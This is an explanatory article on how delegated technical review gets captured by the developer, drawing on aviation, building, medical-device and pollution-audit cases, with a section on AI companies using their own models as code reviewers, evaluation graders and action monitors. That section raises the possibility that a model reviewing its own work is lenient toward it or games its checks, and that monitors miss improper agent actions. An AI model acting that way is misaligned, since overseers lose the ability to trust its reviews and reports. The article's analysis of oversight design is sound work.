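# How delegated technical review becomes captured by the developer it reviews

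## What delegated review is and what it means for it to be captured

In delegated technical review, a public authority or buyer relies on someone else to check a product. A government that wants safe aircraft, or a builder who wants fire-resistant cladding, seldom does the testing and instead accepts the findings of a certifier, a laboratory or a group of engineers. These reviewers often have close ties to the firm that made the product. Delegated review is common in aviation, construction, medical devices, car-making and pollution control.

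Delegated review involves three parties. The authority or buyer depends on the requirement and acts on the outcome. The developer, known in certification law as the applicant or the manufacturer, is the firm whose product is under review. The reviewer judges whether the product meets the requirement, and may be a company, a single engineer, or an AI model where AI developers use their own models to check their work.

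Some reviewers are closer to the developer than others. Often the developer chooses and pays an outside certifier. European makers of medical devices hire "notified bodies", and British manufacturers of building products buy certificates from commercial bodies. Elsewhere the authority delegates its powers to the developer's own employees. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this through its Organization Designation Authorization programme, under which a manufacturer keeps a unit of staff who make findings on the agency's behalf. The FAA now calls these employees unit members, but they appear in documents from the 2010s as authorized representatives. In other cases there is no separate reviewer, and the developer's test department runs the prescribed tests and files the results with the authority. Japanese carmakers have obtained type approval, the government's permission to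 sell a model, largely on the basis of such results.

### Why authorities delegate

Authorities delegate review because they lack the staff and knowledge to do it all themselves. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA delegates to stretch a limited staff, and aviation authorities worldwide do the same to draw on what manufacturers' engineers know about their own products. The FAA has delegated for more than fifty years, and has done so more as aircraft have grown more complex. By 2018, four US manufacturers were approving about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to FAA data the committee cites.

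Speed is the other attraction of keeping review close to the developer. *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a National Academies study of the Space Shuttle's software, includes the US Air Force's account of its outside review teams. The Air Force said these teams caught errors that would otherwise have been missed, but that the more removed a team was from the developers' daily work, the longer its findings took to reach them.

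Delegation does not transfer final responsibility. In US aviation, the applicant must show that its design complies with the regulations and the FAA must find that it does, whoever does the technical work. The agency meant to delegate the review of low-risk or well-understood designs and keep novel and safety-critical ones for itself. On the 737 MAX, it initially delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded, as other investigators had, that the FAA should have kept some of those tasks.

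The safety record of US airlines makes a good case for delegation. Between 2010 and 2018, they flew more than ten million flights a year with one passenger killed, and delegation was heavy throughout. The committee answered that this record had bred complacency. That may be right, but the committee examined only Boeing's unit, so its findings cannot show that delegation to employees generally fails.

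### Five recurring cases

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX airliner in March 2017. Boeing employees did most of the certification tasks, acting for the FAA while Boeing paid them. The plane had a new flight-control function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down based on the reading of a single sensor. MCAS played a central part in two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, that killed 346 people in total.

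Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, burned in June 2017, a year after a refurbishment had covered it in aluminium panels with a polyethylene core. The fire killed 72 people (BBC, *Grenfell's 'path to disaster' that led to 72 deaths*). The Grenfell Tower Inquiry, in *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024), identified the panels as the principal reason the flames spread so fast. Their manufacturer, Arconic, had sold them in Britain since 2008 with a certificate from the British Board of Agrément, a commercial certifier that manufacturers pay.

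Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants with a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body that PIP chose and paid. In 2010, French inspectors discovered that PIP had filled many implants with industrial silicone not approved for medical use. By then, hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

Daihatsu, Toyota's small-car subsidiary, ran safety tests in its own test department and filed the results with Japan's transport ministry. In December 2023 an investigating committee reported irregularities in 25 kinds of test, affecting 64 models. Daihatsu suspended shipments of its entire range.

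In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to submit environmental audits from private auditors whom the plants chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year field experiment on this market and found that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard when the true emissions were typically higher (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

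Gujarat is the only experiment among the five cases. The other four became known because something had already gone wrong, so they help explain how delegated review fails but are poor evidence of how often it does.

### What counts as capture

Capture is a lasting state in which the reviewer's judgements follow the developer's interest when it conflicts with the purpose of the review. When a product is sound, a captured reviewer and an impartial one will both approve it, so a long run of approvals is no evidence of whether the reviewer is captured. Economists have used the phrase "regulatory capture" since the 1970s for agencies that come to serve the industries they regulate, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure applied it to the FAA's dealings with Boeing. In delegated review, whoever makes the technical finding can be captured, whether they work inside the agency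 or outside it.

Capture is easy to confuse with honest error, but honest errors don't consistently favor one side. In January 2013 a lithium battery caught fire aboard a Japan Airlines Boeing 787 that had landed in Boston. US accident investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment had left out the worst effects such a fire could have, and that the FAA had missed the omission when it reviewed the assessment. Even an impartial reviewer can sometimes make a single mistake like that when busy. The Gujarat audits look different because the figures were systematically just under the limit, which favored the plants.

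Incompetence is harder to distinguish from capture, because a reviewer who cannot see defects will also tend to approve products. BRE, the formerly state-owned laboratory that fire-tested insulation for the manufacturer Celotex, had no adequate arrangements for ensuring that its test report was accurate. The Construction Index's *Grenfell report exposes BRE post privatisation failings* quotes the Grenfell inquiry's judgment that this was a serious failure in BRE's systems. A laboratory with that gap will accept a false description from any client, whether or not it favours that client. The FAA, by contrast, had the expertise it needed. Career FAA officials documented for the House committee that their managers had overruled the agency's own specialists at Boeing's behest, over a rudder cable on the 737 MAX and lightning protection on the 787.

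When Duflo and colleagues changed the incentives of pollution auditors in Gujarat, the auditors reported more truthfully and the plants then cut their emissions. An inability to measure pollution therefore cannot explain much of the earlier misreporting.

Fraud against an honest reviewer is also different from capture. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone from TÜV Rheinland's auditors, and a reviewer deceived in this way may have no leaning towards the developer. (The case is borderline, because a Paris appeal court held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.) Boeing did not need to deceive one member of its unit, whose job was to represent the FAA. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's account of an internal email from June 2013, this employee agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, the speed trim system, in order to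 avoid stricter FAA certification requirements and extra pilot training.

Real cases mix fraud and capture. Celotex committed fraud when it manipulated its test at BRE by adding materials that the test report did not mention. The inquiry also found, in the passage The Construction Index printed, that BRE had not taught its staff to keep their distance from clients, and that they were liable to be drawn into relationships that undermined their independence. The inquiry called this danger "undue familiarity", which can develop without bribery.

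Reviewers can also be captured without anyone intending it. A captured reviewer can be sincere, hard-working and confident that the product is safe. The National Academies warned that reviewers who sit inside the development team, using the same checklists and attending the same meetings, risk "unconsciously approving faulty group decisions".

A captured review can also follow every rule. Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification of the 737 MAX complied with FAA regulations, and the Department of Transportation's inspector general agreed that they had followed the established process. But the inspector general also found that the process had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS, and that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure that its members were adequately independent. Whether these findings describe capture depends on the definition. They do not if capture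 means breaking the rules. If it means a lasting bias in judgement, a reviewer can comply with the rules and still be captured, and the only real test is to compare the reviewer's findings with the truth. The House report, written by staff of the Democratic majority, used the word "capture". The inspector general went no further than inadequate independence, which is a more cautious finding and easier to establish.

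### What independence means

Independence refers to the arrangement a reviewer works under, while capture refers to the judgements the reviewer makes. A reviewer may judge fairly with little independence or be fooled despite having a great deal. Independence still needs an exact definition because it is the main thing an authority can design in advance.

In software engineering, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, publishes standard 1012 on verification (checking that a product conforms to its requirements) and validation (checking that it serves its intended use). The current edition, IEEE (2024), covers whole systems and hardware as well as software. An annex to the 2004 edition, IEEE (2005), defined independent verification and validation by three parameters.

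Technical independence requires reviewers who took no part in the development and who form their own understanding of the problem and of how the system solves it. They should also use their own test and analysis tools. If separate tools would cost too much, they may share the developer's, but must first test them for faults that could hide errors in the software. These requirements are meant to give the review a fresh viewpoint. NASA reports in its software handbook that this helps in practice, since its independent reviewers found issues in the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station well into operations, after the agency's best engineers had worked on both.

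Managerial independence means that the organisation responsible for the review is separate from those that develop the product and manage the programme. The reviewers decide which parts to examine, which techniques to use, what schedule to follow, and which problems to pursue. They send their findings to the developers and programme management at the same time, without needing the developers' approval first.

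Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls the review budget. A developer that controls the budget can divert the money, or threaten to, before the reviewers have finished.

These can come apart. The National Academies found that the safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director and not to the Shuttle programme, which made it managerially independent, yet drew part of its review funds from the Shuttle programme, so that financially it was not. IEEE grades five common arrangements accordingly:

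| Form | Who reviews | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate team reporting to the main contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation working side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | The developer's staff, preferably not those who built the product | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
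| Embedded | The developer's staff, working alongside the development team | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

Regulations and standards generally require the classical form where a failure could kill people. Projects use the internal form when nobody has specified a degree of independence and familiarity with the system seems more valuable than objectivity. The grades are matters of judgement, and the two bodies don't fully agree on them. IEEE rates the modified form as financially rigorous because the review has a separate budget, whereas the National Academies point out that its reviewers get both their direction and their funding from the same organisation as the developers.

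The certifiers and auditors in the Grenfell, PIP and Gujarat cases had their own staff and belonged to separate companies, but the developer paid them. Boeing's unit resembles the internal form of independence in these definitions, except that its members also had a legal duty to the FAA. Daihatsu's test department had no independence in any of the three senses. Even a certifier with its own staff and instruments lacks part of managerial independence as IEEE defines it if the developer decides which samples reach the laboratory.

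## How AI developers use their own models to check their work

At the leading AI companies, models now write most of the software, and the same or closely related models check much of it. Engineers still set the goals and approve the results, but they cannot read everything the models produce, so they leave much of the reading to AI verifiers. The FAA delegates for a similar reason, as it has too few qualified people for the volume of work. This arrangement is closest to the embedded form on the IEEE's scale of independence, because the developer builds the reviewer, runs it and decides when to use it.

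### The scale of the work

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed figures. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported that the company released its prospectus for a stock-market listing in October 2026. In an amended version, Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to its codebase in September, according to *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

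Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported lower figures a few months earlier. It put Claude's share at over 80 percent in May 2026 and the typical engineer's daily output in the second quarter at eight times the 2024 level. The company may not have counted the same thing each time. The May figure covers only lines merged into production software, while its leaders' earlier public estimates of 90 percent or more included scripts and experimental code. Anthropic also warned that counting lines exaggerates productivity. But volume is the right measure of a reviewer's workload, because every line needs checking whether or not it was worth writing.

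Anthropic uses ratings from its own models to estimate how much of its AI research and development work Claude leads. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it put that share at 26 percent in August 2026, up from about 1 percent early in the year. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), Claude did none of that work fully autonomously, and it collaborated with people on more than 90 percent of the company's research.

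### Code review

When an engineer or an AI agent at Anthropic proposes a change to the codebase, a Claude reviewer checks it for bugs and security flaws before it can merge. The change's author is usually a version of Claude too. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy head of information security, calls Claude the "primary creator and reviewer". Clinton adds that an internal Claude tool merges more than half of all code, while human engineers are responsible for final approval.

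A person can be accountable for approving code without reading it. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to developing software with agents, recommends layers of AI review and reserves human review for regulated and critical code. The company has a practical reason to limit human review, which became a bottleneck once its engineers began to produce much more code.

Anthropic tested the reviewer on the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service and found that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of them. That is a real gain, since skilled engineers had missed those bugs, but the other two thirds would still have reached users. Anthropic also says its engineers wrote the faulty code, so the test mostly measured how well Claude reviews people's work and is poor evidence of how well it reviews its own.

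### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI has said more about how it built its reviewer. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes training it as part of Codex, the company's coding agent. Earlier AI reviewers usually saw only the lines that a change added or removed, perhaps with a little surrounding code. This is fast, but a change that looks correct in isolation can still break another part of the program that depends on it. OpenAI gave a GPT-5 model access to the whole project and let it run code. The model then caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms, and dedicated training improved it further.

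OpenAI's main design decision was which of the reviewer's errors to tolerate. Recall is the share of real faults a reviewer finds, and precision is the share of its comments that are right. OpenAI accepted "modestly reduced recall" in return for precision and the trust of the programmers who use the tool. It reasoned that people would bypass a reviewer that was slow or raised too many false alarms, and so lose its protection.

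Trębacz and colleagues express the aim as a formula. The reviewer should make the comments for which this quantity is highest:

*p* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *p*) × *F*

Here *p* is the probability that the comment is correct, *S* the loss avoided by catching the fault, *V* the effort of having a person check the comment, and *F* the damage a false alarm does. A comment is worth making when the total is above zero, which happens when *p* exceeds (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*). Suppose that checking a comment takes ten minutes and a false alarm wastes another twenty. The reviewer should then comment on a fault that would waste an hour only when it is at least 38 percent sure, but 5 percent is enough for a fault that would waste ten hours.

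The answer depends heavily on whose losses *S* includes, which the formula doesn't specify. A fault in a billing system may take up an hour of the programmer's time but do far more harm to customers. If *S* includes only the programmer's time, the reviewer will not report faults that customers would want to know about.

Programmers can also adjust the balance through instructions in their request or in a file stored with the code. This is sensible for an everyday tool, since few people want comments on spelling mistakes in a private notebook. It would be strange in certification, because the applicant would be telling the laboratory how strict to be.

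When OpenAI trains models to write code, it uses automated checks that are more sensitive than its deployed reviewer. They aim to catch as many mistakes as possible, and false alarms matter less. These checks can draw on extra information about the task, whereas the deployed reviewer often has to guess what the programmer intended. Trębacz and colleagues argue that a single verifier would risk failing at both jobs. The deployed reviewer's recall is therefore lower partly because OpenAI chose to suit how people work, and not only because the technology is limited.

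By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests (proposed code changes) a day, as well as every pull request inside OpenAI. It commented on 36 percent of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely by itself in the cloud. Authors changed their code in response to 46 percent of these comments, compared with 53 percent of the comments on human-written changes. The figure for OpenAI's engineering work overall was 52.7 percent. More than 80 percent of user reactions to the reviewer's comments were positive. OpenAI also saw fewer merged changes that later needed bug fixes, though it gave no number.

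Most of these results measure whether authors found the comments useful. They provide little evidence about recall, because a missed fault produces no comment to accept or reject. They also show that the author of a change can overrule the reviewer by ignoring its comments, which happened in nearly half of cases. Some of the ignored comments were presumably wrong or trivial, but the acceptance rate does not distinguish them from sound warnings.

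Trębacz and colleagues tested recall on known faults. They took faults that an earlier AI reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, then varied how much computation a new reviewer could use to find them. Even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, the new reviewer found a large share of the serious faults. This supports the best argument for AI review, that finding a flaw in a finished change takes less searching than writing the change. But the reviewer consistently found more of the known faults in human-written code than in Codex's, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster as its computation was reduced. The test also left out any fault that the earlier reviewer had missed, so true recall could be lower.

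The Codex writer and the Codex reviewer are the same underlying model given different tasks. OpenAI watches for signs that the model is learning to game its own checks, but Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clean way to measure this. They compare how often the reviewer makes useful comments on Codex's code and on people's code, find similar rates, and conclude that oversight has not weakened meaningfully. That conclusion seems stronger than the evidence supports, because the comparison covers only the comments the reviewer makes. It would miss any faults the reviewer fails to flag because it shares the writer's blind spots or is lenient toward its own output. Trębacz and colleagues are more cautious about how people use the tool, and warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

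### Tests and specifications

A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Coding agents commonly write tests along with the code, so the same agent decides how its work is checked. *Models should verify each other*, a set of teaching slides from UT Austin, describes a program that keeps data for several client companies in one shared store. The program labels each entry only with a user number, so user 7 at one company can receive the data of user 7 at another. An agent adds the company to the label, writes a test, runs all the tests and declares the fix correct.

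Such a test is useful only if the old, faulty code fails it. The old code fails the test in the example because the test creates user 7 at two companies and requires two separate entries. A reviewer can confirm this by running the test against the old label. Without this check, a passing test may show only that the agent wrote a test its code could pass.

The slides recommend having another company's model do the review, so that Claude checks Codex's work or the reverse. The reviewer sees the change and the acceptance criteria, but not the author's explanation, which could lead the reviewer to make the same mistake. It can read the code but not edit it. The author must respond to every finding, and may dispute one by citing evidence, which the reviewer checks. If the two still disagree about a serious fault after a fixed number of rounds, a person decides. This gives the review some of the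 technical independence the IEEE asks for, although the developer still chooses the reviewer. A leading AI company may also be reluctant to show its unreleased code to a rival's model.

Tests can only check software against what somebody has asked for, and models increasingly help write those requirements as well. In the workflow that Anthropic's playbook describes, each stage ends with a saved document that the next stage starts by reading. The sequence runs from a statement of intent to a specification, a plan, code with its tests, and finally review findings. Agents also monitor the finished software in use. When it breaches a set limit, they diagnose the problem and write a new statement of intent, which restarts the cycle.

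People can correct any of these documents, and the written record makes this easier than in a long conversation with an agent. But a mistake in the specification carries through to everything based on it. If the specification requires separate entries for separate users but doesn't account for two companies using the same user numbers, the code can pass the tests and the reviewer can truthfully report that it meets the specification. A model that writes all of these documents may well overlook the same problem at every stage.

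### What a proof checker guarantees

A test covers only the cases that somebody thought to try. Suppose the repaired label joins the company's number to the user's. User 7 gets the label 17 at company 1 and 27 at company 2, so the test passes. But user 23 at company 1 and user 3 at company 12 both get the label 123, so the leak is still there. A proof would have to show that two labels are equal only when both the company and the user are the same, and no valid proof of that exists for the faulty design because the statement is false.

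AI models can write such proofs in a formal language for a proof checker to examine. The checker takes a precise statement, the definitions used in it and a proposed proof. It compares each step with a fixed set of logical rules and either accepts or rejects the whole proof. In Lean, a widely used proof checking system, a small core program called the kernel does the final checking. If the kernel is sound, it will reject an invalid proof even if the rest of the software has bugs, no matter how the model wrote the proof.

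Proof checking is the layer of review least open to capture. The checker is not an AI model, and its result does not depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasively it is explained. The company can overturn a rejection only by changing the proof, the statement or the rules. An outsider with the files can also easily repeat the check on another computer, even with a different checker, which is seldom possible with an AI reviewer's judgement.

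An accepted proof guarantees that the statement follows from the definitions and axioms, the basic assumptions of the logic. The checker does not test those assumptions, so an author who adds a convenient axiom can prove almost anything. Lean also lets an author fill a gap in a proof with a placeholder, though it issues a warning. It can list every axiom a proof relies on, including placeholders, but a person or another program has to check the list.

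A proof about software also assumes that the mathematical description matches the program people actually run. A proof about how the labels are formed does not cover another part of the program that ignores them, or a compiler that translates the code wrongly. And the checker cannot detect when the author has proved the wrong statement.

### Grading safety evaluations

In a safety evaluation, the developer puts a model in a situation where it could do harm, for instance by answering a dangerous request or cheating on a task, and records what it does. Evaluations often produce too many transcripts for people to read, so a model grades each one against a set of criteria. Researchers write the criteria and can overturn a grade if they read the transcript. The grader may be a different model from the one under test, but it often comes from the same company and sometimes from the same model family.

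Anthropic has used Claude to grade Claude's coding work, which is a measure of ability, not safety. It reports that Claude succeeded at 76 percent of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, with a Claude model judging which sessions succeeded. Some of that rise could in principle come from the judge grading newer models' work too leniently, and the percentage alone cannot rule this out.

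In another Anthropic experiment, researchers picked 129 moments at which a person working with Claude had taken a research session in an unhelpful direction. They showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's next step or the person's was better, and the experiment included a check on this judge. The judge preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, 51 percent of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64 percent of the time.

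The researchers then repeated the test on 127 moments where the person had made a strong choice, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. So the judge does not pick Claude's suggestions regardless of their quality. It could still have a milder bias, which would matter little when comparing success rates of 51 and 64 percent. But in a safety evaluation where a model misbehaves in two runs out of a hundred, a grader that passes a few bad runs could hide nearly all of the problem.

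### Monitoring other models

Monitors check what a model does while it is working. Some read its written reasoning, some examine its internal activity, and others look at the actions it is about to take. The monitor then usually allows the action, blocks it or alerts a person.

Reuters reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. The company screens every action before an agent carries it out. It made more than a billion such decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000. At more than 370 decisions a second, the screening has to be automatic, though people could review the blocked actions, which numbered at least 21,000 over the month. Reuters does not identify the screening system, so it is unclear whether that system uses the same model as the agents.

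The monitor may block few actions because the agents rarely try anything improper, or because it rarely detects when they do. To find out which, somebody would have to plant forbidden actions and count how many the monitor stops, or have people examine a random sample of the actions it allowed. The day before Anthropic published its figures, OpenAI said it would begin regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour, and disclosed six cases. Such reports help outsiders see what can go wrong, but they can include only behaviour that somebody noticed.

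### Which roles of certification are filled

Certification normally divides the work among an authority, a developer and a reviewer. Often a test laboratory also produces the measurements, and an accreditor checks that laboratories and reviewers are competent and impartial. An AI company that checks its own work performs three of these five roles.

Outsiders fill a small part of the reviewer's role. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.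 Its assessment concerned the pace of research, not whether a given piece of code is correct.

The authority's role is largely unfilled in the United States, where the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, as Chan and Huamani report. No American agency has to find that a new model meets a safety standard before its developer releases it, as the FAA must for an airliner. OpenAI measured the recall of its own reviewer and Anthropic tested its own judge for bias, but no outside accreditor licenses either model to review, so none could withdraw a licence if the model reviewed badly.

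| Role | Task in certification | Counterpart at an AI company | Who fills it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Sets the requirement and decides whether the product may go on sale | Managers who approve a release | Nobody independent of the company, in the United States |
| Developer | Designs the product and shows that it complies | Engineers, and the models that write code, specifications and proofs | The company |
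| Reviewer | Judges whether the evidence meets the requirement | AI code reviewers, graders and monitors, and the engineers who give final approval | The company, with outsiders such as METR on some questions |
| Test laboratory | Runs the tests and records the results | Test suites, proof checkers and simulated environments | Mostly the company, on computers it controls |
| Accreditor | Checks that reviewers and laboratories are competent and impartial | The company's own studies of its AI verifiers | Nobody independent of the company |

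## Financial dependence on the developer

A reviewer depends financially on a developer that chooses it, pays its fee and can hire another reviewer next time. This dependence can reward leniency without any bribe or threat, because manufacturers will tend to leave a certifier that refuses more products than its rivals do, and the more lenient firms will grow.

### When leniency pays

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a 1985 working paper by Tirole published in a journal in 1986, contains the standard economic model of a supervisor who sides with the person supervised. A principal wants work done, an agent does it, and a supervisor watches the agent on the principal's behalf. Conditions may be easy or hard, and the agent knows which. The principal sees only how much the agent produces, so in easy conditions the agent can pretend they are hard and do less work for the same pay.

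The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of the conditions and sometimes learns nothing. Supervisors in this model cannot forge proof, but they can hide it and claim to have found none. An agent in easy conditions will therefore pay the supervisor to hide it, up to what the secret is worth. The principal can prevent this by paying the supervisor at least as much for producing the proof as the agent would pay to suppress it. The principal can also change the agent's pay so that the secret is worth less. Both remedies are costly, so a supervisor who might collude is worth less than an honest one, though often still worth having.

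In delegated review, the authority is the principal, the developer is the agent and the reviewer is the supervisor. If the reviewer finds a failed fire test and hiding it would save the developer $1 million, the authority may have to make an honest report worth that much to the reviewer, which a flat fee does not do. Collusion is also easier here than in most workplaces, because a developer can legally reward its reviewer with next year's contract, while an employee would have to bribe a supervisor secretly.

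A reviewer can also help the developer by failing to monitor it. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) added this possibility to Tirole's model in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*. In their version, the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring, so there is never any proof to hide. They found that the principal can ignore this form of collusion if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. Where measurement is expensive, a reviewer who skips it saves money as well as pleasing the developer.

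A much simpler condition captures the reviewer's side of the choice. To shade a report is to make it more favourable than the evidence warrants. Shading pays when

*q* × *V* > *d* × *P*

Here *q* is the chance that a refusal loses the client, *V* the value of that client's future fees, *d* the chance that the authority detects the shading, and *P* the penalty if it does.

Suppose a reviewer who refuses to shade a report in the developer's favor has a 50 percent chance of losing a client whose future fees are worth $100,000. Refusing then costs the reviewer $50,000 on average. If the authority detects 5 percent of shaded reports and the penalty is $500,000, shading costs only $25,000 on average, so the reviewer is financially better off shading. If the authority detects 20 percent, shading costs $100,000 on average, and the reviewer is better off refusing. The two costs are equal when the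 authority detects 10 percent.

An authority that can detect only 5 percent of shaded reports could raise the penalty above $1 million instead, but a small firm may not have $1 million to lose. Or the authority could choose the reviewer itself. The reviewer then cannot lose the client by refusing to shade a report, so *q* falls to zero, and even rare detection makes honesty the better choice unless the developer bribes the reviewer.

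A laboratory also relies less on each customer when it has many. A laboratory with one large customer may not survive losing it, but a laboratory with fifty small customers can survive losing one of them and has much more to fear from losing its licence, because it would then lose all fifty.

The condition leaves out conscience, which stops many people from shading a report even when they would gain from it. It also treats shading as a deliberate choice. Some psychologists think auditors cannot remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, even if they intend to be honest. If that is right, penalties and rewards might have little effect, because auditors would not know they were shading their reports.

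### The Gujarat experiment

The pollution audits in Gujarat are the best test of these ideas. When the state's High Court created the system in 1996, it tried to limit the conflict of interest. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for inaccurate reports. No audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row.

These rules did not work. Duflo and colleagues found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. The regulator could have struck these auditors off, but it considered their reports unreliable and did little more than formally review them. In the condition above, *P* was high under the rules, but *d* was close to zero.

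The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed under the old rules. For the others, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew about these backchecks but not when or where they would happen. The median backcheck took place ten days after the audit.
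- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took unannounced readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, whose auditors had no reason to expect them. In 29 percent of cases, the ordinary audits had falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit.

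Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants were within the limit for airborne particles, and that 73 percent were in the narrow band between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The engineers found only 19 percent in that band and 59 percent over the limit. If plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply, the engineers' readings would have bunched in the same band. Some of the engineers' readings were much lower than the reported ones, which suggests that auditors wrote down a safe figure without measuring. Tirole's model doesn't allow for this kind of fabrication, because its supervisor can only hide evidence.

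Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 80 percent, but auditors still placed 39 percent of particle readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the backchecks.

Some firms audited plants under both sets of rules at the same time, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at the plants under the new rules. So the improvement cannot have come only from better auditors joining the scheme, or from extra income making auditors more honest overall. The difference is also hard to reconcile with the idea that auditors cannot help being biased. A stricter comparison, which sets each firm's readings against the backchecks at the same plants, finds a difference in the same direction, but the sample is smaller and the result could be due to chance.

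Plants cut their pollution in response. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants under the new rules than at those under the old rules. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants and from water pollution. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, which fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for extreme polluters. A few very high readings at plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped such readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think the readings were genuine.

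The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the scheme got all of them. Duflo and colleagues doubted that some would work alone. Without random assignment, for instance, a plant could still look for a lenient auditor, even if a central pool paid the auditor. The timing offers some clues, since auditors reported higher pollution from the start, before their pay depended on accuracy, and their figures jumped again when accuracy pay began. Higher fees alone probably did little, because proper measurement added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs and the scheme paid only about 21,000 more than plants did.

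Backchecking one reading in five is also a stronger deterrent than it sounds. If an auditor invents ten readings, there is an 89 percent chance that the engineers will repeat at least one of them. One discrepancy proves little, because pollution varies from day to day, but an auditor whose readings are always too low will soon stand out.

This remedy suits pollution because a second team can measure the same chimney ten days later. It would be harder to apply to a judgement that a flight-control system is safe enough, because two honest engineers might disagree and no measurement can show which of them is right.

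### Credit ratings

Companies that sell bonds usually pay for the credit ratings that investors rely on. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of whether this affects the ratings. One of them, Griffin and Tang (2011), compared two teams at a single agency that rated collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans sold as investments. One team produced the ratings and was closer to the business side, while the other monitored them afterwards. The monitoring team's judgements were more accurate, and the gap between the teams predicted later downgrades. Since both teams worked for the same agency, a general lack of expertise is unlikely to explain the gap.

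Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake, as the condition predicts when *V* is larger. The study was observational, and companies that give an agency a lot of business may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that the problem in Gujarat was not limited to small audit firms there.

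Most reforms have not changed the payment model. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to charge for their ratings up front. An issuer can then no longer withhold the fee if it dislikes the rating, but it can still take its next bond to a rival agency. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission argued for making companies change their financial auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Gujarat already had such a rule for auditors of its plants, but they still needed to please the next plant to get work.

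### The Grenfell certifiers

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that by the time of the tower's refurbishment, certificates from commercial bodies had become a powerful marketing tool for British manufacturers of building products. Builders took the certificates as independent assurance, although the manufacturers were the certifiers' customers.

The inquiry concluded that the British Board of Agrément, which had certified the tower's panels, had failed to manage the conflict between attracting customers and being rigorous enough for the people who relied on its certificates. The board tended to accommodate manufacturers instead of holding them to their contracts. But the inquiry also blamed the board's incompetence and its failure to follow its own procedures, so commercial pressure explains only part of the failure.

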